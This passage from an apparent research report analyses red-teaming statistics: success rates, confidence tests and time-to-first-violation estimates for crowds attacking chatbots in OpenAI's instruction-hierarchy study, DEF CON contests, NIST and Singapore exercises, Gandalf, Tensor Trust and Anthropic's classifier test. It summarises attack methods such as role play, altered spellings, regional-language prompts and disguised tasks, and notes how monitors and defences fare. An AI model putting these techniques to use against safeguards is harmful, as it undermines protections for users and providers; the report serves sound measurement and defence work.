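More recent models show the same flattening on prompt injection benchmarks, though these don't use live non-expert participants. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong attacks on that model of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the rates would have reached 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports 3.1% with one attempt and 20.0% within fifteen, where the same assumption would give about 38%. Extrapolating this way from a single-attempt rate will probably overstate the success of repeated attempts, and by more as the number of attempts grows.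 Quoting the single-attempt rate alone understates it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat success on one try and success on at least one of many as different quantities.

The averages 32.84, 52.39 and 43.08 also don't show how the attempts were distributed. If half the tasks against GPT-5-Mini-R got 5 attempts and the other half about 100, the average would still be about 52, but the predicted success rate would fall from 19% to 17.5%. Stopping after a success has the opposite effect on the prediction. Someone who succeeds on the third try and quits is counted as making only three attempts, so the average understates how long people were prepared to continue.

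Such errors can cancel. Users on Crucible made about 32 attempts per challenge on average, and 1.97% of attempts succeeded. From these figures, the formula predicts that users would solve 47% of challenges, and they solved 49%. But the per-attempt rate ranged from 0.03% on the hardest challenge to 28% on the easiest, so the close match is not evidence that attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

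Repeated wins on the same task may also matter. A rate of 1.5% over roughly 8,900 attempts implies about 133 successes against GPT-5-Mini, but workers won only 98 tasks. Against GPT-5-Mini-R, they had between 49 and 62 successes but won only 31 tasks. Either some workers kept succeeding after their first win, perhaps with the same trick, or the researchers averaged the rates for each task. Counting one success per winning task against GPT-5-Mini-R would lower its per-attempt rate to 0.22%, and the formula would then predict wins in 11% of tasks, almost exactly the observed share. It would take a log of individual attempts to tell whether the explanation is repeated wins or differences between tasks.

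### Whether the differences are real

The tests in this part are this report's own calculations and don't appear in the paper. They use the standard formulas for comparing two models given in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). The standard error measures how far a success rate is likely to vary by chance. It is the square root of r(1 − r)/T, where r is the success rate and T is the number of tasks. The standard error of the difference between two targets' success rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives z. If two targets were equally vulnerable, z would still be above about 2 or below about −2 in roughly one test in twenty.

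Retraining lowered success per task from 36.2% for GPT-5-Mini to 11.7% for GPT-5-Mini-R, a drop of 24.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 18 to 31). The standard errors are 2.9 and 2.0 points, or 3.5 for the difference, which gives a z of about 7, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

With the monitor, success fell a further 4.6 points, from 11.7% to 7.1%. The standard error of that difference is about 2.5 points (z ≈ 1.8), and the confidence interval runs from a drop of 9.5 points to a very slight rise. This test therefore doesn't clearly establish that the monitor helped, but it doesn't show that the monitor was useless either. OpenAI would have needed about 630 tasks per target, more than twice as many as it had, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real fall of that size.

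Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers trained an automated attacker against GPT-5-Mini-R, and its success rate stayed lower with the monitor on. This makes it more plausible that the monitor helps, but a program that learns from an enormous number of trials is a poor model of a remote worker who gets 43.

All these calculations treat each task as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The same person worked on several tasks, and the same nineteen task types recurred across people. One skilled worker could account for several successes, and one easy task type for many more. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error about three times larger on one reading-comprehension test. If the same were true here, z for retraining would fall from 7 to about 2.3, just above the usual significance threshold, and z for the monitor would fall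 to 0.6. Three is the largest correction in Miller's examples, so the conclusion about retraining seems to hold.

A proper analysis would estimate how much success varies between people and between task types instead of guessing at a multiplier. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a random-effects model that does this for test questions and groups of questions. Researchers could extend it to people, including repeated measures on the same person. The model needs results for each task rather than three rows of averages. According to the paper, it must also include the right sources of variation, which the first version tried there did not.

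### What the workers were trying to do

The 36.2% figure comes from tasks that tested conflicts between instructions, so it does not mean that a third of untrained people can get GPT-5-Mini to explain how to build a weapon. Besides guarding a PIN, the model might have to avoid a list of banned words or answer in a particular data format. One task forbade the model to print anything that looked like an email address or phone number, and even a company's public contact details counted as a win. The paper lists nineteen single-rule task types of this kind, presumably the nineteen that the workers received.

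The designers deliberately left out requests for harmful content because a program can't score them objectively. This made their judge very dependable. They document errors by AI judges, including one that a short program wouldn't make. The model correctly answered "positive" in lower case, as its system prompt required, but the AI judge declared the attacker the winner.

The monitor's 7.1% also doesn't account for harmless replies that it wrongly blocks. Blocking one doesn't hurt the monitor's result in this test, because the attack had already failed, but in real use it would leave a customer without an answer.

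The researchers describe the 127 workers' schooling and mention varied fields of expertise, but they report no screening for skill at attacking AI. Most of the workers may have been complete beginners, or a few may have practised for months and collected a large share of the bounties. The rates are for this group, working for money on these nineteen kinds of task.

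## What paid crowds and public events have found

Researchers paid crowds to attack chat models several years before *IH-Challenge*. The models in two early datasets are long obsolete, so the success rates are only of historical interest, but the data still show how a paid crowd behaves.

### Paid crowds from 2020 to 2022

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) describes the older dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. Crowdworkers chatted naturally with a research bot while trying to provoke an unsafe reply, and the same workers marked each reply as safe or unsafe. The bots were very small by today's standards. Ganguli and colleagues, who used a similar method two years later, list three of them, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

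The workers and bots exchanged 78,874 messages in 5,784 dialogues, or about 14 per dialogue. Of these messages, 30,932 (39%) were offensive. This percentage is not a success rate, because it counts messages from both sides, and people trying to provoke a bot write many offensive messages themselves. If the bots wrote half of the messages, the offensive share of their own messages could in principle be anywhere from zero to 78%.

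Ganguli and colleagues' dataset is much larger. Their 324 workers made 38,961 attacks, each a short conversation, and rated about 35% of them successful. The workers faced four types of research model:

- a plain model, which saw one sample conversation so that it would behave like an assistant
- a prompted model, which saw 14 samples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour
- a model with rejection sampling, which wrote 16 replies and showed the worker the two that a separate scoring model considered least harmful
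- a model that the researchers had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback

The 14 samples made no discernible difference in the workers' own ratings. Rejection sampling gave the best protection, though the researchers suspected that it worked largely by making the model evasive. The paper is often cited for its finding that models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, but this result comes from the scoring model. The researchers had used the same scoring model to train these chat models, and they acknowledge that it was bound to score them well. The workers' ratings, which are cruder but more independent, showed no clear trend with size.

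The overall figure of 35% mostly reflects attacks on the weakest targets. The largest prompted model received 17,739 attacks, or 46% of the total, because the researchers needed its conversations as training data. Together, the plain and prompted models received about 70% of the attacks.

The 35% figure also mostly reflects the work of a few people. Around 50 workers made about 80% of the attacks, more than 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. At two sets of five conversations an hour, 600 attacks take 60 hours, so by the end the heaviest contributors were no longer non-experts. Some workers also padded their output by repeating the same request for an insult and changing only the group it targeted, which was a quick way to earn more because they were paid per set. The comparisons between models stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for prolific workers and differences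 in skill, but the 35% is a simple total without those adjustments.

Other judges would have counted different attacks as successes. Three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 conversations from the largest prompted model and the largest model trained with human feedback. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When they reduced the ratings to success or failure, kappa was 0.49 for the attacker and the three reviewers together, and 0.55 for the reviewers alone. In a group of 916 attacks that asked for people's private details, some apparent successes were not real leaks, because the model had made up the addresses it supplied.

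Requests for advice on violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to draw out offensive language, and attempts to get help with lying or cheating also succeeded relatively often. The crowd's nearly 39,000 attacks left large gaps. Nobody tried to get harmful computer code, although the models had been trained on some code. The data also contained no attacks that asked the model to play a malevolent character, which worked on the version trained with human feedback when the researchers tested it informally. Role play has since become one of the most familiar jailbreaks.

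### DEF CON 2023

The Generative Red Team Challenge at DEF CON 2023 drew 2,244 people over two and a half days. They included experienced hackers, members of the public and 220 students, most of them from outside the security field. The published totals don't separate these groups, so they give no success rate for non-experts.

Contestants at Defcon could choose from 21 tasks, such as extracting a hidden credit card number, getting the model to claim to be human and obtaining instructions for spying on someone. According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, they had 50 minutes for all 21, or less than two and a half minutes per task.

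Some companies supplied research models with little safety training for the eight targets, while others supplied complete systems with additional safety layers. This description comes from the organisers' transparency report, which OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces in part. The organisers left the company names off the conversations. An overall success rate therefore averages over lightly safety-trained research models and systems close to deployed products, all from 2023 or earlier.

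The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give the totals. When contestants thought they had completed a task, they submitted the conversation for grading. They submitted 6,384 conversations, and the graders accepted 2,702. The success rate again depends on the unit:

| Unit | Total | Accepted results as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 6,384 | 42.3% |
| Conversations | 17,469 | 15.5% |
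| Messages from both sides | 164,208 | 1.6% |

Conversations averaged 9.4 messages, so a contestant typically wrote four or five prompts before stopping or starting again. There was one accepted result for every 61 messages, or about 30 prompts. This figure includes failed conversations and repeated wins, so it measures total work, not how long a typical person needed.

Two of the averages on the slides don't match the totals. The slides give an acceptance rate of 45.39%, but the totals work out to 42.3%. The higher figure would be right if the graders had ruled on only about 5,950 submissions, so perhaps some were still waiting for a decision. The slides also give 3.82 conversations per person, but 17,469 conversations among 2,244 people is 7.8 each, and there is no obvious explanation for the difference.

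The average contestant had 1.2 accepted results, but the three prizewinners had 58 between them. The graders accepted 81% of the winners' submissions, about twice the overall rate. The winners were evidently good at judging what the graders would accept, regardless of how skilled they were at attacking models. The slides don't show how many people had at least one success, so the per-person success rate is unknown.

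Press coverage gave success rates for three of the tasks. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports 76% for faulty maths, 61% for false geography and 45% for false law. These are almost certainly shares of submitted attempts, as the article describes them, rather than shares of conversations, although the article also calls the 2,702 accepted results "submissions". Contestants held 1,668 conversations on the maths task, 1,069 on geography and 435 on law. If the percentages were shares of conversations, these three tasks would account for about 2,100 of the 2,702 successes. The other eighteen tasks would then have succeeded in only about 4% of conversations, which is hard to reconcile with the article's description of the chatbots as poor at protecting sensitive information.

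Contestants submitted only the conversations they believed had worked, so the 76% acceptance rate for maths measures how often they were right about that. It doesn't support ITPro Today's conclusion that contestants had the easiest time with maths. A wrong sum is easy to recognise, while a false claim about the law had to be verifiable on Wikipedia, and a contestant in a hurry could easily have mistaken an odd but real law for an invented one. Comparing the difficulty of the tasks would require accepted results as a share of all conversations on each task.

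The pooled 15.5% also depends on which tasks people chose. The credit card task had the most conversations, at 2,350. The least popular task had 191, and in it contestants had to show that the model treated a minority group inconsistently because it was overcorrecting.

According to the transparency report, the most successful strategies were hard to tell from ordinary use. Contestants asked for stories, set up role play or spoke as if they were experts, and the models often agreed with them even when the contestants were wrong. A user who is confidently mistaken could get the same false answer without intending an attack.

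### DEF CON 2024

The 2023 contest rewarded single bad outputs. A single bad output is of little use to a developer because it doesn't show whether the failure happens once in three tries or once in ten thousand. The organisers changed the rules for the next year.

In August 2024, 495 people tested OLMo, an open research model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes the contest as a bug bounty, in which a software maker pays outsiders who report faults. A panel from OLMo's safety programme compared each report with the model's documentation and paid when the report showed that the documentation needed to change. A contestant in 2023 could score with a single arithmetic error, but in 2024 another such error would presumably have earned nothing if the documentation already warned that OLMo was unreliable at arithmetic. The contestant would have needed enough examples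 to rule out a fluke and show that the model was worse than described, or bad in a way that nobody had described.

Shea-Blymyer explains in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* that the organisers were looking for major flaws instead of one-off jailbreaks. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* called the new emphasis on process and rigour a step in the right direction, which it probably is for a developer who wants to know what to fix.

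The change makes the contest a worse measure of what non-experts can do, because the share of reports that a panel accepts depends on writing, sampling and knowledge of the documentation as well as on skill at getting forbidden output. A beginner who jailbroke OLMo in two minutes but couldn't write it up would have counted as a failure. The prize for the best single submission went to Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, which is unsurprising since the contest asked for a small piece of research.

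### NIST's exercise with the American public

NIST's 2024 pilot also moved away from jailbreaks, but its tasks suited ordinary people better because failures, such as peanuts in a recipe for someone with a nut allergy, took no specialist knowledge to spot. The 457 people who enrolled in the public exercise attacked chatbots that planned meals, gave travel advice or answered questions about television. NIST chose these subjects as harmless stand-ins. A plot spoiler represented private or dangerous information, an invented landmark represented a confident falsehood, and a recipe with a forbidden ingredient represented the risks of personalised AI, such as harmful bias.

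NIST counted a violation when a chatbot released prohibited content or withheld permitted content. A television chatbot therefore broke the rule if it gave away a show's ending or refused to name an actor's other shows. In most jailbreak studies, that refusal would count in the model's favour.

The pilot's annotators reviewed 508 dialogues. In what NIST calls calibrated decisions, they found a violation in 49 of 267 cases (18%). In the uncalibrated decisions, they found a violation in 185 cases and none in 445, so 29% of the clear verdicts were violations. They couldn't tell in another 111 cases. These percentages are not red-teaming success rates, because the 508 dialogues also include field testing by ordinary users and a set of scripted questions.

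NIST does separate the three kinds of testing in its risk scores, which run from 0 to 10, with higher scores for greater risk. It gives scores for three example applications on the question of whether the chatbot broke its rules:

| Application | Scripted questions | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel advice | 3.00 | 3.87 | 3.42 |
| Television | 5.00 | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| Meal planning | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |

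Red-teamers produced higher scores than ordinary users on all three applications, as expected, though the gap for travel was small. The meal planner did worst on the script, a set of eight everyday requests about hamburgers and hot dogs with conditions such as a nut allergy or coeliac disease. It is reasonable to compare scores across a row, but NIST warns against comparing applications with each other because each had a different task. The scores aren't percentages, so a 4.24 doesn't mean that 42% of attacks worked.

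The sources differ on the number of targets. Kennedy and colleagues write that the public red team attacked three language models. In NIST's report, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues count seven applications from five organisations in the pilot as a whole. Both counts may be right if several applications used the same model or if the public saw only some of them. Kennedy and colleagues give neither the number of attempts nor a success rate for the public exercise or for the in-person follow-up, which targeted office software and other applications from four companies.

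### What local knowledge added in Singapore

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a challenge on cultural bias with Humane Intelligence, the non-profit that had also helped to organise DEF CON 2023 and the NIST exercise. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) covers two rounds, one held in person in November with 54 people from nine countries and one held online in December with 308 people from seven countries. Participants tested four models under code names: Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Aya 23 and SEA-LION, a model developed in Singapore.

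The in-person participants were experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. Many may have been non-experts at attacking AI, but some clearly knew the technology. The organisations that sent the six participants from Japan included a national research centre for language models and the Japan Deep Learning Association (University of Tokyo, 2024).

Participants flagged replies that they considered biased, and trained annotators decided which to accept:

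| Round | Participants | Flagged | Accepted | Share accepted | Accepted per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 54 | 2,209 | 1,335 | 60.4% | 25 |
| Online | 308 | 3,104 | 1,887 | 60.8% | 6 |

IMDA's summary gives about 30 successes per person for the in-person round, but its totals work out to 25. As at DEF CON, the acceptance rate excludes replies that participants read but did not flag. The two groups had nearly identical rates, so they were about equally good at predicting the annotators' verdicts. The experts' higher output is less informative because they came to Singapore for a scheduled half-day exercise, while online participants could log in at any time over twelve days.

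The organisers told the in-person participants to write as ordinary users with no hostile purpose, so the exercise was closer to field testing than to jailbreaking. IMDA concludes that bias is not uncommon in everyday use and often appears after a single prompt, since 86.1% of the successes took only one turn. That percentage is partly a result of the scoring, which the organisers designed to encourage single-turn prompts because they wanted them for building automated tests later.

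Prompts in regional languages produced 69.4% of the successes, and English prompts produced 30.6%. IMDA takes this as an indication that safeguards are weaker outside English, but notes that participants' command of each language had some influence. These figures are shares of successes rather than success rates, so the same split could appear if the models were equally biased in every language and people tried more prompts in the language they spoke best. A count of attempts in each language would show which explanation is right.

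Local knowledge was more clearly useful in deciding what to look for. Before the challenge, the participants helped list the main bias concerns in each country. India added caste and South Korea added physical appearance, neither of which was among the shared categories. Participants also found that asking for positive descriptions worked well for eliciting stereotypes. A model that might avoid naming a country's poorest city or ugliest people would readily name the richest city or the province with the prettiest people, which repeats the same stereotype in positive terms.

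### Exercises in 2026

In January 2026, IMDA ran a second challenge, on getting applications to leak secrets. More than 80 invited participants from 14 countries had three hours to extract hidden strings from seven simulated applications, each in both English and a regional language. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives success rates per attempt for four types of attack, with the regional-language figures averaged across countries.

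| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the purpose through indirect wording or dialect | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Altering the spelling or encoding of words | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Using politeness, authority or cultural convention | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Presenting the request as a technical or other legitimate task | 46.3% | 47.3% |

IMDA writes that the applications were more vulnerable to most of these attacks in regional languages than in English. The difference was large for altered spelling, moderate for indirect wording and one percentage point for disguised tasks. For cultural approaches, the applications were more vulnerable in English. The results support the narrower claim that safeguards that recognise particular English words or phrasings may miss their equivalents in Khmer or Burmese.

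These rates are far above the 1.5% per attempt that remote workers achieved against GPT-5-Mini, but the Singapore targets were much easier. They ran on two open models with 27 billion parameters, and one of the easy applications had a system prompt telling it that security was no concern and to trust the user completely. Every participant solved at least one challenge in each language, but only six solved all fourteen challenges.

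The participants don't count as non-experts either, because many worked in AI research or cybersecurity, and all received hands-on training in attack methods and a practice session before the contest.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), a summary of early observations, reports that one participant needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to extract a secret in English, but got it at once in Khmer from the same application. In that summary, the English attack that worked was an argument about the model's instructions and the Khmer one was a simple question, but in a later report the participant used the same simple question in both languages. The later report also describes a simple Khmer question that failed with one secret and succeeded with another, although nothing else had changed. Because chance can affect the result this much, one fast success in Khmer is weak evidence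 about the language.

The participants' observations about wording are more persuasive because they drew on knowledge an outsider would lack. The Singaporean team found that colloquial Malay worked better than formal Malay translated from English. A Japanese participant instead succeeded with very formal phrasing that resembled an official instruction, after the equivalent English request had failed. The Vietnamese team solved its easy challenges within 30 minutes but did not get comparable results when it tried Vietnamese prompts on applications in other languages, such as Malay.

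No public exercise in 2026 appears to have published a success rate for lay people attacking current commercial chatbots. The Singapore challenge used simulated applications and trained participants. NORC's *THIA Red-Teaming Summary* (2026) describes a smaller test that included non-technical staff, but it had only five testers, all from NORC, the research organisation running the test. The assistant they tested is for people who care for older adults and is available only in research studies.

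## Time and attempts to the first violation

Time to first violation is the number of minutes or attempts a participant takes to get a reply that the judge counts as a violation. A success rate doesn't include this information. Someone who gets a forbidden answer after two minutes and someone who gets it after two hours each count as one success, although far fewer ordinary users would keep going for two hours.

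### When the clock starts and stops

Suppose a participant starts reading the instructions at 7:00, sends her first message at 7:05, stops for dinner from 7:20 to 8:00, and gets her first forbidden reply at 8:10, on her twelfth message and third attempt. Her clock time is 70 minutes from the instructions or 65 from the first message. Her active time from the first message, which leaves out dinner, is 25 minutes. All of these figures describe the same evening, so a study has to specify which one it uses.

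Researchers usually have only a log of messages, so they have to estimate active time. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated it for a programme that paid people to attack a guarded version of Anthropic's Claude. The researchers divided the calendar into equal blocks and counted the blocks in which each person used the system. With ten-minute blocks, the participant above would get credit for 30 minutes. They also paid participants $50 to report their own hours and used the answers to calibrate the estimate. They estimated 4,720 hours for the whole programme, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and warn that the self-reports may have pushed the estimate too high.

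The choice of starting point can matter much more. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day online contest in September 2025, in which players tricked specially built chatbots into leaking data or misjudging a case. The median time to a first solve was about 19 minutes from when a player first opened a challenge, but 13.6 hours from the start of the contest. Most of the difference is time when people were asleep, at work or not yet interested. Even the shorter measure includes breaks, which probably explains some of the 11 players who took more than a day. "Fake Friend" measured from the registration of the account instead.

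Time to first violation should be measured up to the message that produced the violation, even if annotators judge it a week later. When participants have to recognise their own success, the measured time also includes how long they take to notice it. In the password game Gandalf, for example, a session counts as successful only when the player enters the right password, so time still accumulates for a player who has coaxed out the password in disguised form but misread it.

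Violations per person-hour is the total number of violations divided by the total hours worked, including the hours of people who found none. It is easy to calculate, but it is a poor measure of how long the first violation takes, because a person who finds one trick and uses it ten times adds ten violations.

### People who stop without succeeding

Leaving out the people who never succeed makes a target look much easier to break than it is. In an invented example, ten participants have an hour each. Four succeed, at minutes 4, 9, 20 and 35. Three give up, at minutes 10, 12 and 30. The other three are still trying when the hour ends.

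The mean time to the first violation among the four successful participants is 17 minutes, and it would be the same if a thousand more people had tried for an hour and failed. The six unsuccessful participants are censored, but the time each spent without success is still informative.

The Kaplan-Meier method estimates the share of people who have not yet succeeded, starting at 1. Each time someone succeeds, it multiplies that share by the fraction of the people still trying who did not succeed at that moment. Those who quit count as still trying until they leave, then drop out of the calculation.

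| Minute | Still trying just before | What happens | Estimated share without a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | One succeeds | 1 × 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 9 | 9 | One succeeds | 0.90 × 8/9 = 0.80 |
| 10 and 12 | 8, then 7 | Two quit | 0.80 |
| 20 | 6 | One succeeds | 0.80 × 5/6 = 0.67 |
| 30 | 5 | One quits | 0.67 |
| 35 | 4 | One succeeds | 0.67 × 3/4 = 0.50 |
| 60 | 3 | Time runs out | 0.50 |

The share reaches one half at minute 35, so the estimated median is 35 minutes, about twice the mean among the successes. Medical researchers use the method to estimate how long patients live, and security researchers have used it too. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025), a paper on how long software flaws survive, mentions one group that measured the time until an exploit was published instead of the time until a patient died.

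The method assumes that people who quit were as likely to succeed later as those who stayed. This is doubtful in red-teaming, because people tend to quit when they are making no progress. If none of the three who quit would have succeeded within the hour, only four of the ten people would have succeeded by then, and the median would be more than 60 minutes. If all three would have succeeded just after quitting, the median would be 20 minutes. The estimate is also imprecise because the sample is only ten people. The usual formula gives the final 50% a standard error of about 19 percentage points.

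The ten participants worked for 300 minutes in total and produced 0.8 violations per person-hour. The average time without a success during the first hour, estimated by the area under the Kaplan-Meier curve up to minute 60, was about 40 minutes. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a paper on AI agents that assist with illicit tasks, proposes a related score in which "time" is the number of attack strategies tried and a higher value means earlier success. This score is useful when two targets have similar final success rates but one takes much more effort to break.

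### Estimating the median from a success rate

Few studies publish the individual times that a survival curve needs. Many publish a success rate per attempt, and the constant-rate model used earlier to predict success per task can convert that into a median. Setting the chance that n attempts all fail, (1 − p)^n, equal to one half and solving for n gives:

median attempts = ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − p)

The remote workers who attacked OpenAI's three targets succeeded on 1.5% of attempts against GPT-5-Mini, 0.4% against the retrained version and 0.2% against the retrained version with a monitor. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the median number of attempts to the first violation is about 46, 173 and 346, respectively. The means are higher, at 1 ÷ p, or about 67, 250 and 500 attempts, because a few people need far more attempts than most.

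These medians are mostly extrapolated, because the median for the monitored target is about eight times the 43 attempts that workers averaged per task. Rounding adds uncertainty, since a published rate of 0.2% could mean a median anywhere from 277 to 462 attempts.

The model also assumes that a person's hundredth attempt is as likely to work as the first. People who learn from refusals will do better over time, while those who tire or run out of ideas will do worse. Differences between people distort the estimate even if nobody learns or tires. Suppose half of a group has a 10% chance on every attempt and the other half has a 0.1% chance. About 5% of first attempts succeed, so the model predicts a median of 14 attempts to the first violation. The actual median is 33, because the skilled half soon succeeds and the rest hardly ever do. If the unskilled people also give up early, the recorded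 success rate per attempt rises even though nobody has improved.

Players of Tensor Trust, an online game from 2023, show how much people can learn. Each player writes instructions that should make a model say "access granted" only to someone with a secret code, and other players try to get in. The rule they try to break is therefore set by another player rather than by a provider's usage policy. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) released 126,808 attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model that is now obsolete. Only 69,906 had distinct wording, so about 45% repeated an earlier text. Some repeats were probably codes that players had to enter more than once because the model did not always respond consistently.

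But methods also spread from player to player. In the early weeks, most people simply asked for access. Later, many adopted the same role play, and after that a rare string that confused the model. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) describes how the game showed players the text and outcome of every attack on their own account, so they could learn these methods from their opponents. A beginner who joined late might succeed on the third attempt because of thousands of attempts by other people, which the beginner's own count would not include.

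The leading players also reused their attacks against weak accounts, until the designers restricted attacks on lower-ranked players. A success rate from that period would reflect the choice of target as much as the strength of the attack. The released data include a timestamp and a player number for each attack, so researchers could trace each player's attempts up to the first success, but they still would not know which players were non-experts.

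*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) includes this kind of sharing in a simulation of misuse. An attacker's chance of success depends on the time spent, and progress is slower while the safeguards hold. At some point, someone releases a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly every question in a subject. Attackers then keep their progress and continue as if the safeguards were gone, a sudden speedup that a constant rate cannot represent.

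### Attempts in games and contests

None of the tests described so far measured how long a group of lay people took to first breach the usage policy of a chatbot that is still on sale. In the posed-user tests, researchers or investigators typed the prompts. Games have many ordinary players, but they are trying to extract harmless secrets.

Gandalf, where each password unlocks the next level, is the best documented of these games. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) ran a version with randomised defences in October and November 2024, using three OpenAI models that are now outdated. Its 15,448 users submitted 279,675 prompts. Anyone could play, and the data do not show how many players had practised attacking AI systems. The game also described each level's defence to the player, which a real product would not do.

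These are the results for GPT-4 in the version of the game that resembled a general chatbot:

| Defence | Sessions that failed | Average attempts in sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 1.4 |
| Short instruction not to reveal the password | 20% | 4.7 |
| Short instruction and word filter | 43% | 16.4 |
| Short instruction and a second model as checker | 39% | 13.9 |
| Long, detailed instruction | 93% | 33.9 |
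| Long instruction, word filter and checker | 78% | 86.6 |

The averages in the last column leave out every unsuccessful session, like the 17 minutes in the invented example. This can make a strong defence look weak. In a version of the game where the chatbot only summarised text, successful players facing GPT-4o-mini needed an average of 2.0 attempts against all the defences combined, compared with 9.8 at the level with the weakest defence. But 83% of sessions against the combined defences failed. One success in six sessions would give that failure rate, so the 2.0 may come from a single player.

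The attackers' failure rate is lower in the table's bottom row (78%) than in the row above it (93%). Players reached the final level only after beating all the others, which removed most of the weaker players, so the drop doesn't mean that adding defences weakened the target.

Many players also seem to have stopped between levels. In the general version, across all three models, 24.4% of players beat all three middle levels and 0.7% beat the last. Pfister and colleagues report that 2.9% of those who played the last level beat it, which matches 0.7 divided by 24.4. Yet with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about a fifth of the recorded sessions at that level succeeded. Both figures could be right if most people who unlocked the level never sent it a prompt. In that case, many of the people counted as failures in the 2.9% figure never tried the level.

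Gandalf's data also allow a rough conversion from attempts to minutes. Since 2023, more than a million players across all versions of the game have submitted over 40 million prompts and password guesses in a combined 25 years of play. That is about 20 seconds per entry, so the 87 attempts in the bottom row of the table would take about half an hour. Requests for elaborate forbidden content would probably take longer, because people have to read the replies.

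The 19-minute median from the September 2025 contest covers only the 217 players who solved at least one challenge, so it has the same fault as Gandalf's averages. Another 287 people registered but solved nothing. Bozdemir and colleagues do not separate those who tried and failed from those who never opened a challenge. If all 287 had tried, fewer than half of the entrants would have succeeded, and the median time for all entrants would be undefined.

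The records for the hardest challenge are more complete. Of the 217 players, 74 solved it, 96 opened it without solving it and 47 never opened it. The published success rate of 34% is based on all 217 players, but the rate among the 170 who opened the challenge is 44%. A survival analysis would treat the 96 as censored and exclude the 47 because they never started. The contest attracted both security practitioners and newcomers, and the results combine the two groups. The contest's rules concerned planted data and wrong classifications and did not correspond to a usage policy.

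### Anthropic's public test

A public test in February 2025 came closer to measuring how hard it is to get content that a usage policy forbids. For one week, anyone could try to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Separate models called classifiers checked its inputs and outputs and blocked dangerous exchanges. Anthropic reported the results in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), its announcement of the method.

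Participants worked through the eight questions as levels. Anthropic reports that 339 participants passed the first question, six passed the seventh, and four passed all eight. Those four finished on the sixth and seventh days. Only one of them, a two-person team that Anthropic counts as one participant, had what the company judged to be a universal jailbreak.

The share that succeeded depends heavily on who counts as an entrant. The headline figures are 339 "jailbreakers", more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours, but according to a footnote these cover only people who passed at least one question. In all, 13,960 people tried the demo, in more than 800,000 chats and at least 10,000 hours. The four who finished are 1.2% of the 339 but 0.03% of everyone, and 2.4% of everyone passed at least one question. The 339 exclude anyone who worked hard without passing a question, while the full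 count presumably includes many people who typed a message or two out of curiosity.

People who passed a question spent an average of 11 hours on the test, while the others spent about half an hour. The 11-hour average covers all their time on the test, so it doesn't show how long a first violation takes. Much of that time may have come after the first success, as people worked on later questions, and passing one question gives people a reason to continue.

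The totals imply roughly 19 to 30 hours of combined effort per first success. The lower figure assumes that the 339 people who passed the first question did so immediately, so only the other entrants' 6,300 hours count, while the higher one assumes that all 10,000 hours came before a first success. If the success rate were constant over time, the median for one person would be 13 to 20 hours, but that extrapolates far beyond the half-hour that unsuccessful users spent on average. The data cannot show a median because 97.6% of entrants stopped without a success.

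Anthropic points out that the test was easier than a real attack in two ways. People learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in practice it could have investigated users who kept triggering them. On the third day, it announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000, so early and late entrants had different reasons to persist. It did not report entrants' experience, but it describes the response as coming from "the AI security community", so the 339 entrants were probably more skilled than the average Claude user.

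### Hours worked by hired testers

*Llama 2* (2023) gives one of the few published rates of violations per person-hour, though its model is now outdated. Meta red-teamed successive internal versions of this open model in repeated rounds. For the version with 7 billion parameters, the rate fell from 1.8 violating prompts per person per hour to 0.45, or from an average of one every 33 minutes to one every 2 hours and 13 minutes. Meta defined violations by its own risk categories, such as criminal planning and unqualified medical advice.

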